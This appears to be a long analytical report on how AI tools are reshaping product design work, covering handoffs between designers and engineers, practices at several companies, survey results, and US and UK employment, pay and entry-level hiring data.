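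Surveys reach more people but give less information about how much time AI saves. Even if every respondent reported saving time, that would not show whether they saved five minutes a week or five hours. Figma (2025) surveyed its users in January of that year and weighted the answers to represent its customers. According to adplist, in *AI First Designer*, the share who thought AI would significantly affect their work rose only from 23% to 27% in a year. The newsletter argues that designers gain less than programmers because they may spend the time they save reviewing work that no test can check. The survey predates Figma Make, so designers might answer differently now.

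Interviews can reveal savings that a timed task misses. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), several people said they no longer start with precise mock-ups, because they can build a working prototype straight away and test whether the order of screens makes sense. One complained that drawings in Figma used to fill up with comments from designers and developers. If the clinic's designer can show patients a working cancellation screen on the first day, she may avoid a week of revising drawings. The Figma trial couldn't have measured that saving, because every participant had to produce the drawing.

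## How product teams are dividing design work

A working prototype can save a week of revising drawings because teams use drawings mainly to explain a design to one another. The clinic's product manager, designer and engineers all do jobs that take years to learn, so the clinic would struggle to find one person who was good at all three. It would also have to pay that person a programmer's rate even for hours spent interviewing patients.

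### What it costs to hand work over

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI and jobs, describes how a firm chooses to divide work among people. A job with more tasks needs more skills and therefore a higher wage, so a firm would specialise as far as it could if handoffs took no time. In practice, people lose time at every handoff. In the model, the amount lost depends on the step, so it matters where a firm divides the work as well as how often. In one of the paper's examples, a professor keeps a chore because handing it over would take more time than it would save her.

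In a product team, the engineer has to ask about whatever the designer's notes leave out. In *Design has been too settled for too long* (2026), Andy Budd, a former design founder who now invests in startups, describes designers spending weeks after a handoff explaining details in chat, tickets and meetings. Small fixes also wait, sometimes for months, behind features the company considers more urgent.

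Some of the meaning gets lost too. The clinic's engineer receives a new button label, but he wasn't there when three patients lost their appointments because of the old one. When the label doesn't fit on a narrow phone, he might shorten it back to "Cancel."

AI can change where it makes sense to divide the work. Suppose the designer wants a change to the app. She could code it herself in *d* hours, or an engineer could do it in *e* hours after a handoff that takes *h* hours of their combined time. If an hour costs the same for either of them, she should do it herself when

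*d* < *e* + *h*

The table applies this rule to two jobs with invented figures. In both, AI makes the engineer five times faster.

| Job | Designer alone (*d*) | Engineer (*e*) | Handoff (*h*) | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a label, no AI | 8 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | Hand over (3 hours) |
| Fix a label, with AI | 1 hour | 0.2 hours | 2 hours | Designer (1 hour) |
| Build the waiting list, no AI | 400 hours | 80 hours | 10 hours | Hand over (90 hours) |
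| Build the waiting list, with AI | 60 hours | 16 hours | 10 hours | Hand over (26 hours) |

The engineer is still five times faster than the designer at fixing the label, but the designer should now do it because the handoff takes longer than the work. The engineer should keep the waiting list. We should therefore expect designers to take over small changes first and engineers to keep work that needs deep technical skill. The same rule applies when an engineer is deciding whether to design a simple screen without asking a designer.

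The rule leaves out waiting time, which is a reason for the designer to make the change herself, and the risk of mistakes, which is a reason to give it to an engineer. A designer might not notice that her change exposes patients' records, so an engineer would have to check it. If he took 1.5 hours to check the label, the total would be 2.5 hours, and handing the work over would again take less time.

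### When engineering speeds up and design doesn't

Suppose a feature takes five days of design and then ten days of engineering. If AI makes engineering five times faster, engineering takes two days and the total falls from 15 days to seven. Design's share of that time rises from a third to more than two-thirds. The feature is finished only about twice as fast, and it would still take five days if engineering were instant.

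The effect on staffing is larger. Before the change, two engineers finished a feature every five days, and one designer could keep them busy. Now the engineers can finish one every day, so it would take five designers to supply them. With only one designer, they have designed features to build for just a fifth of their time. They will probably spend the rest building things that nobody has designed.

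A speed-up like this led Nate Parrott to start Claude Design at Anthropic. He and two engineers were bringing Claude Code to VS Code, a code editor, and released a beta at the end of September 2025. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, the engineers shipped far more than before, while Parrott says he "was still delivering at the pace I always had". He doesn't say how much faster the engineers became.

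Parrott now thinks that as models get better at building software, the most important work will be having good ideas, getting people to agree on one and collecting feedback early. This work may become the next bottleneck. If the five days of design in the example also shrank to one, the feature would take three days. An extra day spent waiting for the clinic director's approval would then be a quarter of the total.

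Other teams are producing more code too. Designer Fund, a startup investment firm, cites data from Linear, which makes software for planning product work. Across tens of thousands of teams, pull requests per workspace rose 111% in two years. A pull request can be a whole feature or a corrected comma, so the teams didn't necessarily build twice as much.

### What designers say has changed

The largest survey of how design teams are changing is *AI in Design 2026*, which Designer Fund produced with another investor, Foundation Capital, and published in May 2026. It draws on responses from more than 900 designers in over 60 countries and on more than 25 interviews. The table compares some of its results with the previous year's.

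| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use AI for design work every week | 54% | 91% |
| AI tools in regular use, on average | 3 | 7 |
| Say AI has reduced collaboration | 5% | 20% |
| Learn about AI from peers | 24% | 80% |
| Take recommendations from leadership | 32% | 16% |

Half of the designers surveyed had shipped AI-written code in a live product, according to Designer Fund's *Craft* (2026), a chapter of the report. The share was 68% at early-stage startups and 33% at publicly traded companies. Only 20% of respondents called themselves design engineers, people whose job combines design and programming. Even if all of them had shipped AI-written code, about three in eight of the other designers would have too.

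This may be a recent change. When *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* interviewed 22 people in May and June 2025, many used such tools mainly for personal projects or early prototypes. But the interviewees differ from the survey respondents, and the survey counts both a designer who once corrected a label and one who ships every day.

About 65% of the designers said they were taking on more product or engineering work, and 40% said that product managers and engineers were doing more design. The second figure may be too low, because designers may never see a screen that an engineer made without them. To find out whether designers are taking on more work than they are losing, Designer Fund would need to ask the managers and engineers as well.

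Fewer handoffs can also mean less contact between colleagues. Several designers described spending more time alone with prompts and less time working things out with teammates. Some of those conversations were needed only because the work was divided, but in others a designer may have learned that her idea wouldn't work.

The survey covers designers in tech, and those keen on AI were probably more likely to answer it. If more of them answered in 2026 than in 2025, part of the rise from 54% to 91% reflects who took part. Both firms behind the report also invest in technology companies, so they have an interest in the results. Foundation Capital's *How AI is reshaping design in tech* lists Framer and Stripe, which appear in the report's case studies, among its investments. The case studies are useful for learning how a team works, but they are unlikely to feature teams where the new arrangement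 failed.

### Digital and industrial designers

*AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami, November 2026) gives a broader picture because it includes designers of physical products. The researchers asked 337 designers about their most recent project and divided the work into the four phases of the double diamond. The last two rows of the table come from the study's statistical model and are predictions for a typical designer.

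| | Product designers | Industrial designers | UX/UI designers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI in the project | 88.2% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Used AI daily, among those who used it | 54.3% | 28.4% | 60.9% |
| Project was purely physical | 16.0% | 47.9% | 1.0% |
| Used AI to define the problem | 85.5% | 58.7% | 87.2% |
| Used AI to develop solutions | 72.7% | 45.4% | 43.9% |

People in the study chose their own job titles, so its "product designers" include some who make physical things. The type of project seems to matter more than the title. Once Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami accounted for project type, whether the designer was in Iran, and other factors, the difference between the three roles was no longer statistically significant. The odds of using AI on a physical project were a quarter of the odds on a digital one. For example, if 90% of designers used AI on digital projects, about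 69% would use it on comparable physical ones.

The study suggests that current tools may suit fewer of the tasks in physical design, which would limit how far industrial designers can merge their work with other people's. The clinic's designer can ask a model for code and have a working button, but a kettle designer who asks for a picture still needs an engineer to work out the heating element and a factory to make the mould. Image generators made up 20.9% of the AI tools that industrial designers named, a larger share than in either of the other roles. These generators help with early ideas but don't remove the later handoffs.

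The most surprising result is the drop in AI use among UX/UI designers, from 87.2% when defining the problem to 43.9% when developing solutions. Designers make prototypes in the developing phase, where prompt-to-design tools should help most. The questionnaire's list of tools for this phase omitted ChatGPT, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because respondents reported whether they had used AI at all before they saw the list.

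Timing and sampling may explain why these designers seem so much less advanced than Designer Fund's. Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami collected answers from August 2025 to February 2026, so some predate Opus 4.5. They recruited people through professional networks and online groups, and 43% of the designers were in Iran, where access to AI tools may be more limited. Nearly half of the UX/UI designers had only one to three years' experience. The study is a poor guide to how many designers use AI worldwide, but it suggests that the changes at well-known software companies have not reached everyone.

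### Who makes, reviews and ships

At Anthropic, Joel Lewenstein leads about 30 people in product design, user research and content design (the wording in products). He told White that the company assigns one person from each discipline to every main product area. Designers and engineers both write code with Claude. The designers also review many pull requests from dozens of engineers, while their own copies of Claude Code keep sending them finished work to check. Lewenstein said his team was "fighting harder than ever" for half a day to think.

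His content designers built an agent that checks new text against the company's writing guidelines and opens a pull request when something doesn't comply. Reviewing text used to take up half of their job and now takes about 5%. A similar agent could check the clinic's buttons for a minimum size, but it would have trouble judging whether the waiting list was fair.

At the trading firm Jane Street, engineers still control the code that people use. In *I design with Claude more than Figma now*, Edwin Morris, a designer at the firm, describes adding an AI prompt to a search box in an internal tool. He wrote down the problem and his proposal, gave them to Claude, and built a working version inside the firm's code. He then used it for days, changing keyboard shortcuts and wording. He says such refinements would have taken days or weeks of discussion at his previous job, or never have happened.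 He can show a prototype like this to users before submitting it to the engineers.

Morris had not found AI useful for tasks he was already good at, but it helped once he joined a firm whose programming language he didn't know. This fits the Figma Make trial, where product managers gained more than designers. However, when he gives engineers a finished feature, they have little to contribute except checking the code. Jane Street therefore treats his prototypes as proposals. Engineers can question the design, then write the production version themselves and take responsibility for it. There is still one handoff, but the engineers receive something they can try instead of a drawing they have to interpret.

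Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents, has a handful of designers and nearly twenty times as many engineers. According to Designer Fund's *How Sierra's design team keeps up with an engineering org*, the designers first used AI to fix small visual faults that engineers posted in a chat channel. One designer, Wayne Fan, found this satisfying but decided it made him "the 51st engineer". He was correcting individual screens while the engineers kept making the same mistakes.

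The designers now concentrate on the components that engineers use to build screens. They replaced about 18 versions of the product's data table with one flexible component that includes sorting and search. Engineers make and ship most of the screens, and designers can't review each one. The work put into a good component benefits every screen that uses it, so this arrangement becomes more attractive as engineers produce more screens. It works less well for something new that has no existing component, such as the clinic's first waiting list.

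Stripe, the payments company, has extended prototyping to product managers. General tools kept producing screens with the wrong fonts and components, so Owen Williams, a design manager, built Protodash, which generates prototypes from Stripe's design system. Ioana (2026), in *how design gets done in 2026, part 3*, reports that a designer or manager can get a realistic prototype in about two minutes. Colleagues review the working prototype, and on at least one project engineers used it as their specification. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *This week on How I AI*, as many product managers as designers use the tool, and Williams, who was nervous about this at first, thinks it has improved relations between the two groups.

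Some designers deliberately keep AI out of much of their work. Designer Fund's *How tech's most craft-obsessed team uses AI* reports that Isha Kumar, a designer at Linear, uses it for only 20% to 30% of her new design work, mostly for small fixes and for prototypes of unusual cases. Linear's chief executive, Karri Saarinen, worries that code makes a team commit to an idea too early. He also thinks many projects fail because colleagues are trying to solve different problems, so they can't agree on a solution and end up with a compromise between those problems. A quick prototype won't settle such a disagreement if, for example, a clinic's director wants a screen that fills empty appointment slots and its receptionists want one that reduces phone calls.

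### More freedom and less cover

*The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design* (Budd, 2026) gives an optimistic and a pessimistic account of what happens to designers in such teams. In the optimistic one, designers need less permission. They have always had to persuade others to fix things, because they couldn't change the product themselves. Suppose the clinic's designer has argued for a year that patients should be able to cancel by replying "no" to a reminder, but the engineers have always had more urgent work. She can now build a rough version in an afternoon and show that it works.

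In the pessimistic account, the same freedom exposes designers whose ideas were never very good. Budd points out that designers could always blame a lack of engineering time, sometimes correctly. In other cases, the designer's supposedly better idea was only a criticism of what had shipped. Once the clinic's designer builds her reminder, she has to decide what happens when a patient replies "maybe", or "no" to the wrong appointment. Budd expects the strongest designers to gain influence and many average ones to become less necessary.

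There is good evidence that some designers need less permission to ship code. Designer Fund reports that about 60% of Shopify's designers now put code directly into the live product. At Fin, the customer service company formerly called Intercom, the head of design decided in June 2025 that every designer would ship code that quarter, and Ioana writes that they had all done so three months later. The company gave each of them a working copy of the software to develop on. This access, which the company has to grant, probably matters as much as the AI model.

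Gusto's *Evolving from designers to builders* describes design managers objecting when a leader proposed that every designer ship a pull request at a team meeting. Some thought designers should focus on other work. Permission may also be harder to get where more can go wrong, which would be consistent with the lower figure at listed companies. For example, a clinic might let its designer change a label but not the code that controls who can see a patient's records.

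There is much less evidence that AI exposes weak designers. No study here compares designers' results before and after they could ship their own ideas. In Designer Fund's survey, 73% of designers felt rising expectations for output, quality and speed, but only 8% of leaders said their companies had changed how they measure performance. A company that counts pull requests could easily reward a designer who ships many bad ideas. It would have to record what each change was meant to achieve, and later check whether it succeeded, to find out which designers had good ideas.

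Budd's own argument gives another reason for doubt. He worries that product managers and engineers will bypass designers, because many companies can't tell great design from "plausible design", which looks coherent, uses the right components and mostly works. A company that can't tell the difference also won't notice which of its designers are weak, unless someone there watches users or measures results.

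Designers risk being bypassed, since an experienced manager with Figma Make was almost as fast as a designer working by hand. Chad, in *The Last 20% and Who's Asking Why?*, describes a product manager's prototype that was beautiful but rested on three unchecked assumptions about what users wanted, and nobody had established that the product needed those screens.

Stripe's experience suggests that managers can make prototypes without pushing designers out, at least when designers control the components and still take part in reviews. But Budd warns that designers could end up policing components and tidying flows that others have decided, which he calls "maintaining the furniture". Sierra's designers spend much of their time on components, but they see this work as a way to influence hundreds of engineers.

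The same work can therefore fit either account, depending on whether designers also help decide what to build. The clinic's designer has lost influence if she supplies the date picker but learns about the waiting list only when it ships, even if many screens use her date picker. But if she also brings her patient interviews to the meeting where the director chooses the next feature, she may have more influence than when she drew every screen herself.

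## Jobs, pay and entry into the profession

The clinic could value its designer's judgement more than ever and still decide it needs her only three days a week. How much paid work AI leaves for designers depends on how long each design takes and how many more designs people order when prices fall.

### How cheaper design can create work

Suppose AI cuts the human hours in each design by 20%, and designers pass on the whole saving through lower prices. Clients will then order more designs. Economists describe how strongly buyers respond to a price with a number called the elasticity of demand, *e*. When the price falls to 0.8 of its old level, the number of designs that clients order grows by a factor of 0.8^(−*e*). Each design takes 0.8 times as many hours as before, so total hours change by a factor of

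0.8 × 0.8^(−*e*) = 0.8^(1−*e*)

The table applies this formula, and its last column shows what would happen if AI halved the hours and the price.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Extra designs ordered after a 20% cut | Change in total hours after a 20% cut | Change in total hours after a 50% cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | −20% | −50% |
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −29% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% | +41% |
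| 2 | +56% | +25% | +100% |

Designers lose work if the elasticity is below 1 and gain work if it is above 1. A bigger saving increases the loss or gain.

Jakob Nielsen has argued that demand for design will grow a lot. In UX Design Institute's *AI & UX*, an interview from what he called year two of the AI revolution, he criticised the "fixed work fallacy", the belief that there is only so much UX work to do. If that were true, doubling productivity would halve the number of designers, as in the table's first row. Nielsen predicted that AI would double designers' productivity in about five years, and that the world would have three times as many UX people in ten. He reasoned that a vast number of products are hard to use, and that more companies would fix theirs if good design cost less.

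Tripling the workforce would take a very strong response from buyers. If each person gets twice as much done, three times as many people will produce six times as much design. For lower prices alone to create that much demand, the elasticity would have to be about 2.6. If productivity doubled again in the second five years, demand would have to grow twelvefold, and the elasticity would have to be about 1.8. Nielsen also expected new and more complex inventions to need design, so lower prices wouldn't have to create all the demand. But he now expects people to play a much smaller role in UI design.

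Most product designers are employees working on one part of a larger product, which makes demand for their work less sensitive to its cost. Suppose design is 10% of the cost of an app, and the elasticity of demand for apps is 2. If AI cuts the design hours needed per app, and therefore design costs, by 20%, the app becomes only 2% cheaper. Companies order about 4% more apps, and total design hours fall by 17%. If AI also halves all the other costs, the app becomes 47% cheaper, companies order about three and a half times as many, and total design hours nearly triple. Cheaper engineering could therefore help designers' employment more than cheaper design.

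These calculations assume that every design still needs some human hours. If a model could do the whole job as well as anyone, clients could order a hundred times as many designs without hiring any designers. Nielsen's argument against the fixed work fallacy therefore implies continued jobs for designers only as long as people contribute something that clients will pay for and can't get from a model.

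### If software agents replace screens

Demand for design could also fall because people need fewer screens. A patient might tell the assistant on her phone that she can't come on Tuesday, and the assistant could cancel the appointment by contacting the clinic's computer directly, without her ever seeing the "Cancel" button that the clinic's designer made.

Ilya Birman, who designs interfaces and teaches the subject, gives four replies to people who think interfaces are becoming unnecessary in *Interfaces in the Age of AI*, published in late November 2026. He starts by agreeing with them, and says interfaces were always unnecessary, because people mostly put up with them to get something from a computer, and a good designer tries to eliminate them.

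His second reply is that people with servants have always kept some tasks for themselves because they enjoy the control and sense of authorship. He expects people to use interfaces for pleasure and therefore to demand better ones. This is plausible for editing photos or planning a holiday, but few people will enjoy cancelling a medical appointment themselves.

Birman also points out that AI products have confusing interfaces. He calls ChatGPT's modes, sidebars and switches "a complete mess", with enough work in it to occupy a designer for a lifetime. That work could disappear if assistants get better at recognizing which mode a user needs.

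His last reply is the strongest. Someone has to decide what an agent can do in a product, what each action is called, what information it needs and what it returns. The clinic's designer would have to decide whether an assistant may cancel an appointment without asking the patient again, and what it should tell the patient about the next free slot. She would need to understand patients to do this well, just as she did when she was designing the button.

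This shows that designers' skills would still be useful, but companies might need fewer designers. A dozen well-defined actions might replace forty screens that somebody had to lay out for several phone sizes. Engineers already define how programs exchange information, so companies might give them the new work. But the clinic would still need screens for patients without an assistant, and it might pay for both for some years.

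In *The death of design*, a response to an article by Ioana, Beck complains that people in the industry have quickly accepted the idea that agents will replace most digital product tools without properly considering whether it makes sense. For example, a chart of the week's appointments lets a clinic's receptionist spot a gap at a glance. To learn the same thing from an agent, she would have to know what to ask.

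### Employment and pay in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts three kinds of designer separately. Its "web and digital interface designers" are the closest match to product designers in software firms. Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026) collects the bureau's figures, including the May 2025 pay and employment data that the bureau released a year later.

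| | Interface designers | Graphic designers | Industrial designers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees, May 2025 | 113,330 | 197,830 | 33,490 |
| Median pay | $104,000 | $62,960 | $83,910 |
| Change in median pay since 2015, after inflation | +17.8% | −1.2% | −8.0% |
| Projected growth in jobs, 2024–2034 | +7.0% | +2.1% | +3.2% |

The number of graphic designers fell from 214,260 to 197,830 in one year, a drop of 7.7%. Their median pay rose by 2.7%, which roughly matched inflation, but the median can rise without anyone getting a raise. If five designers earn $40,000, $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, the median is $60,000. If the two lowest-paid lose their jobs, the median rises to $70,000.

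The 17.8% real increase in interface designers' pay is probably an overestimate. The bureau had no separate category for them in 2015, so Adobe used the figure for web developers. The bureau's current median for web developers and digital designers together is $99,520, about 13% above the 2015 figure in real terms. That is still much better than the other two groups did.

The survey behind these figures leaves out self-employed people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' wider estimate, in *Web Developers and Digital Designers*, is that interface designers held 132,700 jobs in 2025, about 3% more than its estimate of 128,900 for 2024. Industrial designers held an estimated 35,400 jobs in 2025, compared with 30,600 in 2024, according to the bureau's *Industrial Designers* and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

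A 16% rise in industrial designers' jobs in one year is hard to believe. It amounts to 4,800 jobs, while the bureau expects the occupation to add only 900 over the next ten years. Estimates for small occupations can vary a lot, so the rise is not good evidence that companies are hiring many more industrial designers. The figure for graphic designers should be more reliable because there are about six times as many of them, but a one-year change there also calls for some caution.

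The categories also overlap. The bureau's description of industrial designers includes people "sometimes called user interface designers" who make electronic devices easy to use. An employer could move its graphic designers from one column of the table to another by calling them product designers, without changing their work.

In its newest projections, from August 2026, the bureau expects jobs for interface designers to grow by 6% between 2025 and 2035 and jobs for industrial designers by 2%, compared with 3% for all occupations. It expects online shopping to keep creating work for interface designers, but warns that AI may slow the growth in their jobs by making them more productive and by letting people in other occupations do basic web development.

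These projections may not allow enough for recent progress in AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) refers readers to case studies of how it includes AI in its forecasts, but those case studies reflect what it knew in June 2024, when none of the models in Contra Labs' blind test existed. Even the May 2025 employment count predates Anthropic's launch of Claude Design by eleven months.

### The report that design jobs are growing

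*AI Was Coming for Your Design Job* (North, November 2026) claimed that design jobs were growing and that companies treated AI as an intern. Its evidence is that UK design employment rose by 15% between 2020 and 2025, to 2.27 million, and that the UK design economy grew by 40% between 2019 and 2023.

North took these figures from a Guardian article of 7 September. They match those in the Design Council's *Design overtakes retail sector as biggest contributor to the UK economy* (2026), released the same morning. The council calculated them from official UK statistics, so the November article contains no employment data from 2026. The 40% growth figure ends in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. It is not adjusted for inflation, which was about 22% over the period, so real growth was closer to 15%.

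The "design economy" also includes many people whom most readers wouldn't call designers. Design Council's *Design Economy 2022* (2022) counts civil engineers, urban planners, tailors and systems architects, as well as the administrators and accountants in any industry where at least 30% of workers are designers. The council counts computer programming as one of those industries. The new edition uses the same definitions, according to Design Council's *Design Economy FAQ* (2026). About 1.88 million of the 2.27 million people work in design occupations, so roughly one in six isn't a designer even by the council's broad definition.

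Most of the growth was in digital work. Design Council's *Design Economy Policy Asks* (2026) reports more than 222,000 new roles in digital design since 2020, about three quarters of the total increase. Dezeen's *Design overtakes retail as biggest contributor to UK economy* adds that digital design grew by 26%. These figures imply that the rest of the design economy grew by only about 7% in five years. The digital group includes systems architects, so some of the increase could be people who don't design screens.

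The Design Council is more cautious than the articles that quote it. Cat Drew, its chief design officer, told Dezeen it was probably too early to see AI's effect in data for 2020 to 2025, and that the council may have "captured a peak in the trend". She said growth in graphic design had slowed between 2023 and 2025. This resembles the American pattern, in which graphic designers are doing worse than interface designers. Dezeen also mentions a World Economic Forum survey that ranked graphic design among the jobs most at risk from AI but forecast growing demand for UX and UI designers.

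The British figures could also miss the people AI affects first. The council says official data don't fully capture freelancers and sole traders. If AI took work from a freelance logo designer, the statistics might never show the loss. The number of design firms has fallen, and more designers now work in companies with over 500 employees.

### Separating AI from other causes

Designers would probably have had a difficult few years even without AI. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap and people were spending more time online. Interest rates then rose sharply. Higher rates make companies start fewer new apps, because an app costs money now and earns it later. Companies that had hired too many people stopped hiring or laid some off. This slowdown began at about the time ChatGPT and the first popular image generators came out.

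One way to separate these causes is to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it can't. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had picked out 18 occupations that it expected AI to affect. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while employment overall rose by 0.8%. The group includes medical secretaries, whose numbers were growing fast, so employment in the other occupations combined fell by more than 0.2%.

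Gizmodo's *American jobs with AI exposure really are starting to disappear, data show* reports that graphic designers are on the list. Their employment fell 7.7%, compared with 4.8% for customer service representatives, the job that lost the most people. The bureau identified these occupations in a 2024 report, before it had the new figures, so it couldn't have chosen them for their job losses. But the comparison can't rule out reasons other than AI for graphic designers' bad year.

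Job advertisements in the UK suggest that some of the slowdown had nothing to do with AI. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) divides occupations into four groups by how much AI could affect them. Growth in advertisements has slowed in all four groups since a peak in 2023, and AI can't easily explain a slowdown in the jobs it affects least. Advertisements have grown most in the least exposed occupations since 2012, but ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so AI probably isn't the only cause of that gap. PwC's comparison covers all occupations, so it doesn't show how designers did.

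The bureau's estimate of interface designers' jobs rose while graphic designers' employment fell. Over-hiring at technology companies is a poor explanation for this difference, because about 27% of American interface designers work in the information industry, which includes software publishers, and a slump in technology should have hit them hard. AI fits the pattern better, since a shop can make a poster with an image generator, while an app has to work for thousands of people. However, companies also cut advertising when money is tight, and many graphic designers depend on it. AI probably contributed to the fall in graphic designers' employment, but these figures can't show how much.

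AI should affect freelance work sooner than employment, because clients can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. New Bearings summarises *Payrolls to Prompts*, a February 2026 study in which the expense-management software company Ramp tracked what companies bought from 2021 to 2025. More than half of the businesses that had paid for freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped completely by 2025. These platforms' share of company spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while AI models' share rose from zero to 2.85%. Graphic design was among the worst-affected categories. The summary gives no separate figure for product designers.

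The study estimates that companies spent three cents on AI for every dollar they saved on freelancers. At that rate, replacing all the lost freelance work would cost less than 1% of what they now spend on AI models. Nearly all of their AI spending must have gone on other things, so the two trends could be partly unrelated.

The figure for companies that stopped is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Many businesses hire a freelancer once, for a logo or a brochure, and never need another. If half of the companies that used freelancers in 2018 had also stopped by 2021, the later figure would not be unusual. Some companies may also have started hiring the same freelancers directly, to avoid the platform's fees.

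A stronger test would look at what happened to similar jobs just before and after an image generator came out. Suppose monthly jobs for logo designers on a platform fall from 1,000 to 720, while jobs that the generator can't do fall from 1,000 to 900. The second group shows roughly what would have happened to the logo jobs anyway. The estimated effect of the generator is therefore

1 − 0.72/0.90 = 20%

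This method removes the effect of interest rates if they reduce both kinds of work equally. It would give the wrong answer if, for example, clients always cut logo work first in a downturn.

### Why beginners may feel it first

Even a small decline in a profession's employment can greatly reduce openings for newcomers. Under the bureau's 2024 projections, American interface designers would have about 9,100 openings a year. Growth would create 900 of them, and the other 8,200 would replace people who had retired or changed occupation. If employment shrank by 3% a year instead, employers would leave about 3,900 of those 8,200 jobs unfilled. Newcomers would then have about 4,300 openings a year, less than half the projected number.

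Graphic designers may already be in a worse position. The same projections imply that about 7.3% of them leave the occupation each year. At that rate, a 7.7% fall in employment would mean that employers as a whole replaced none of those who left. Some firms hired beginners while others were cutting staff, and the employment count isn't exact. But a graduate looking for a first job in 2025 would have been competing with experienced designers who had just lost their jobs.

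Companies also have a reason to cut beginners' jobs first. Suppose the clinic's hospital group used to employ a junior designer to resize images and draw error messages, and a senior designer spent five hours a week teaching her. A model can now do the routine work for a few dollars, and the senior designer can spend those five hours on other work. The hospital group can hire experienced designers trained by other companies. But if every company does this, there will eventually be few experienced designers to hire.

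Wong, in *The Grunt Work Is the Point*, argues that juniors learn while doing dull tasks because they are near colleagues who talk to clients and criticise each other's work. If so, a company that gives the stock-photo search to a model also removes the junior's reason to be near those colleagues. Foley (2026), in *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost*, reports a similar worry from D&AD, a British organisation for designers and advertisers, which found that the industry was cutting things AI can't replace.

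How serious this is depends on how fast AI improves. If companies still need experienced designers in 2036, those that stop training people now will be short of them. If Nielsen is right about superintelligence by around 2030, a beginner hired today might only just have become experienced when models overtake her. In that case, there might never be a shortage.

AI could also make beginners more attractive to employers. A tenth of American interface designers earn less than $53,750, about half the median. If AI helps beginners do nearly the same work as experts, a company might prefer to hire the cheaper beginners. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) cites a study in which an AI assistant made one large company's customer-support staff about 15% more productive and helped the newest workers most. In the Figma Make trial, product managers likewise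 gained more than designers. But customer support has many standard answers that a newcomer can borrow, while a junior designer may not notice what is wrong with a screen that AI produces.

Payroll records could show which effect is stronger, because they list workers' ages, jobs and employers. Suppose that, within the same companies, the number of designers under 26 falls by 12% while the number of older designers rises by 2%. In jobs that AI hardly affects, the number of workers under 26 falls by 3% and the number of older workers rises by 1%. The gap between the young and older groups is then 14 percentage points among designers and 4 points in the other jobs. The 10-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of AI's effect on young designers, because a company that had hired too many people or was struggling with its loans would probably have cut beginners in both kinds of job.

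The Design Council says British employers report both a skills shortage and graduates who aren't fully ready for work. It wants the government to support entry-level recruitment. Drew told Dezeen that automation was gradually reducing the jobs that help young people get started. Some of the decline begins at school and has little to do with AI. The number of pupils taking Design and Technology at GCSE, the exams that most English pupils sit at 16, fell by 68% between 2014 and 2024, and the number of people teaching it halved.

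### Which skills employers want

Employers increasingly want designers who can use AI. In Creative PEC's *Creative Industries Skills Audits* (2026), British design employers and others in the sector overwhelmingly mentioned a need for AI skills. They wanted to use AI to find ideas, do research, make prototypes and images, and handle business tasks such as managing customer relationships. Of the design employers that planned to take on more staff, 41% also expected to need environmental skills, compared with 28% across the creative industries.

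Popa and colleagues looked for similar changes in 157,552 job advertisements published in English between 2018 and 2025. Their software searched each advertisement for phrases such as "prompt engineering" or "data entry" and counted how many advertisements per 1,000 mentioned each kind of skill. Mentions of AI skills rose sharply after 2021, and mentions of routine tasks such as data entry and manual coding fell.

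However, the advertisements came from several public collections, and this mixture may have produced much of the trend. Three of the collections consist of AI jobs, and another is a sample of ordinary American jobs from 2019. Suppose 2% of ordinary advertisements mention AI skills every year, and all advertisements for AI specialists do. If the specialists' share of the sample rises from 1% to 20%, the number of advertisements mentioning AI skills rises from about 30 to 216 per 1,000, even though no ordinary employer has changed its requirements.

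The study also treats design as a single sector and finds the relevant advertisements by searching for phrases such as "creative direction". That phrase is more likely to appear in an advertisement for an art director than in one for a product designer. The results are therefore weak evidence about product designers. A better study would follow the same employers and job titles over time.

Designers' work shows the demand for designers who can code more clearly than these advertisements do. Many of the designers in Designer Fund's survey already ship AI-written code, and their employers will probably start to expect this from new recruits. A beginner who can correct a label in the live product saves the company a handoff from her first week.

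Popa and colleagues also cite research on millions of job advertisements, which found that employers were asking for degrees less often and for specific skills more often. Design was already fairly open to people without the right degree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that digital designers may not need a particular qualification if they can show good work or relevant experience. Industrial designers, though, typically need both a degree and a portfolio.

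AI makes a portfolio less informative, because anyone can now fill one with polished screens. Employers might respond by watching candidates work on a problem, which would be fairly good for talented beginners. Or they might rely more on previous jobs, which beginners don't have.

### The fear of falling behind

Many experienced designers are worried as well. In Adobe Design's *When AI-generated output is effortless, experience is your edge*, a speaker describes asking a conference room of experienced designers and teachers whether they had felt behind on AI during the previous 18 months. Almost all of them raised their hands. When the speaker asked what they feared AI would take from them, they said they were afraid their skills would become irrelevant.

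A show of hands is a poor survey, since people can see how their neighbours answer and those who feel behind may be more likely to attend such a talk. But the result fits Designer Fund's finding that most designers felt that expectations at work were rising. Designers may feel behind even when they are learning quickly, because the tools change before they have mastered them.

Nielsen's advice in the UX Design Institute interview adds to the pressure. He said designers wouldn't lose their jobs to AI but would lose them to "somebody who uses AI" if they didn't use it themselves. This is good advice for one designer, but if the clinic employs two and both learn to work twice as fast, neither has an advantage over the other, and the clinic may still have only enough work for one. Whether the second finds another job depends on how many other clinics decide they can now afford a designer.
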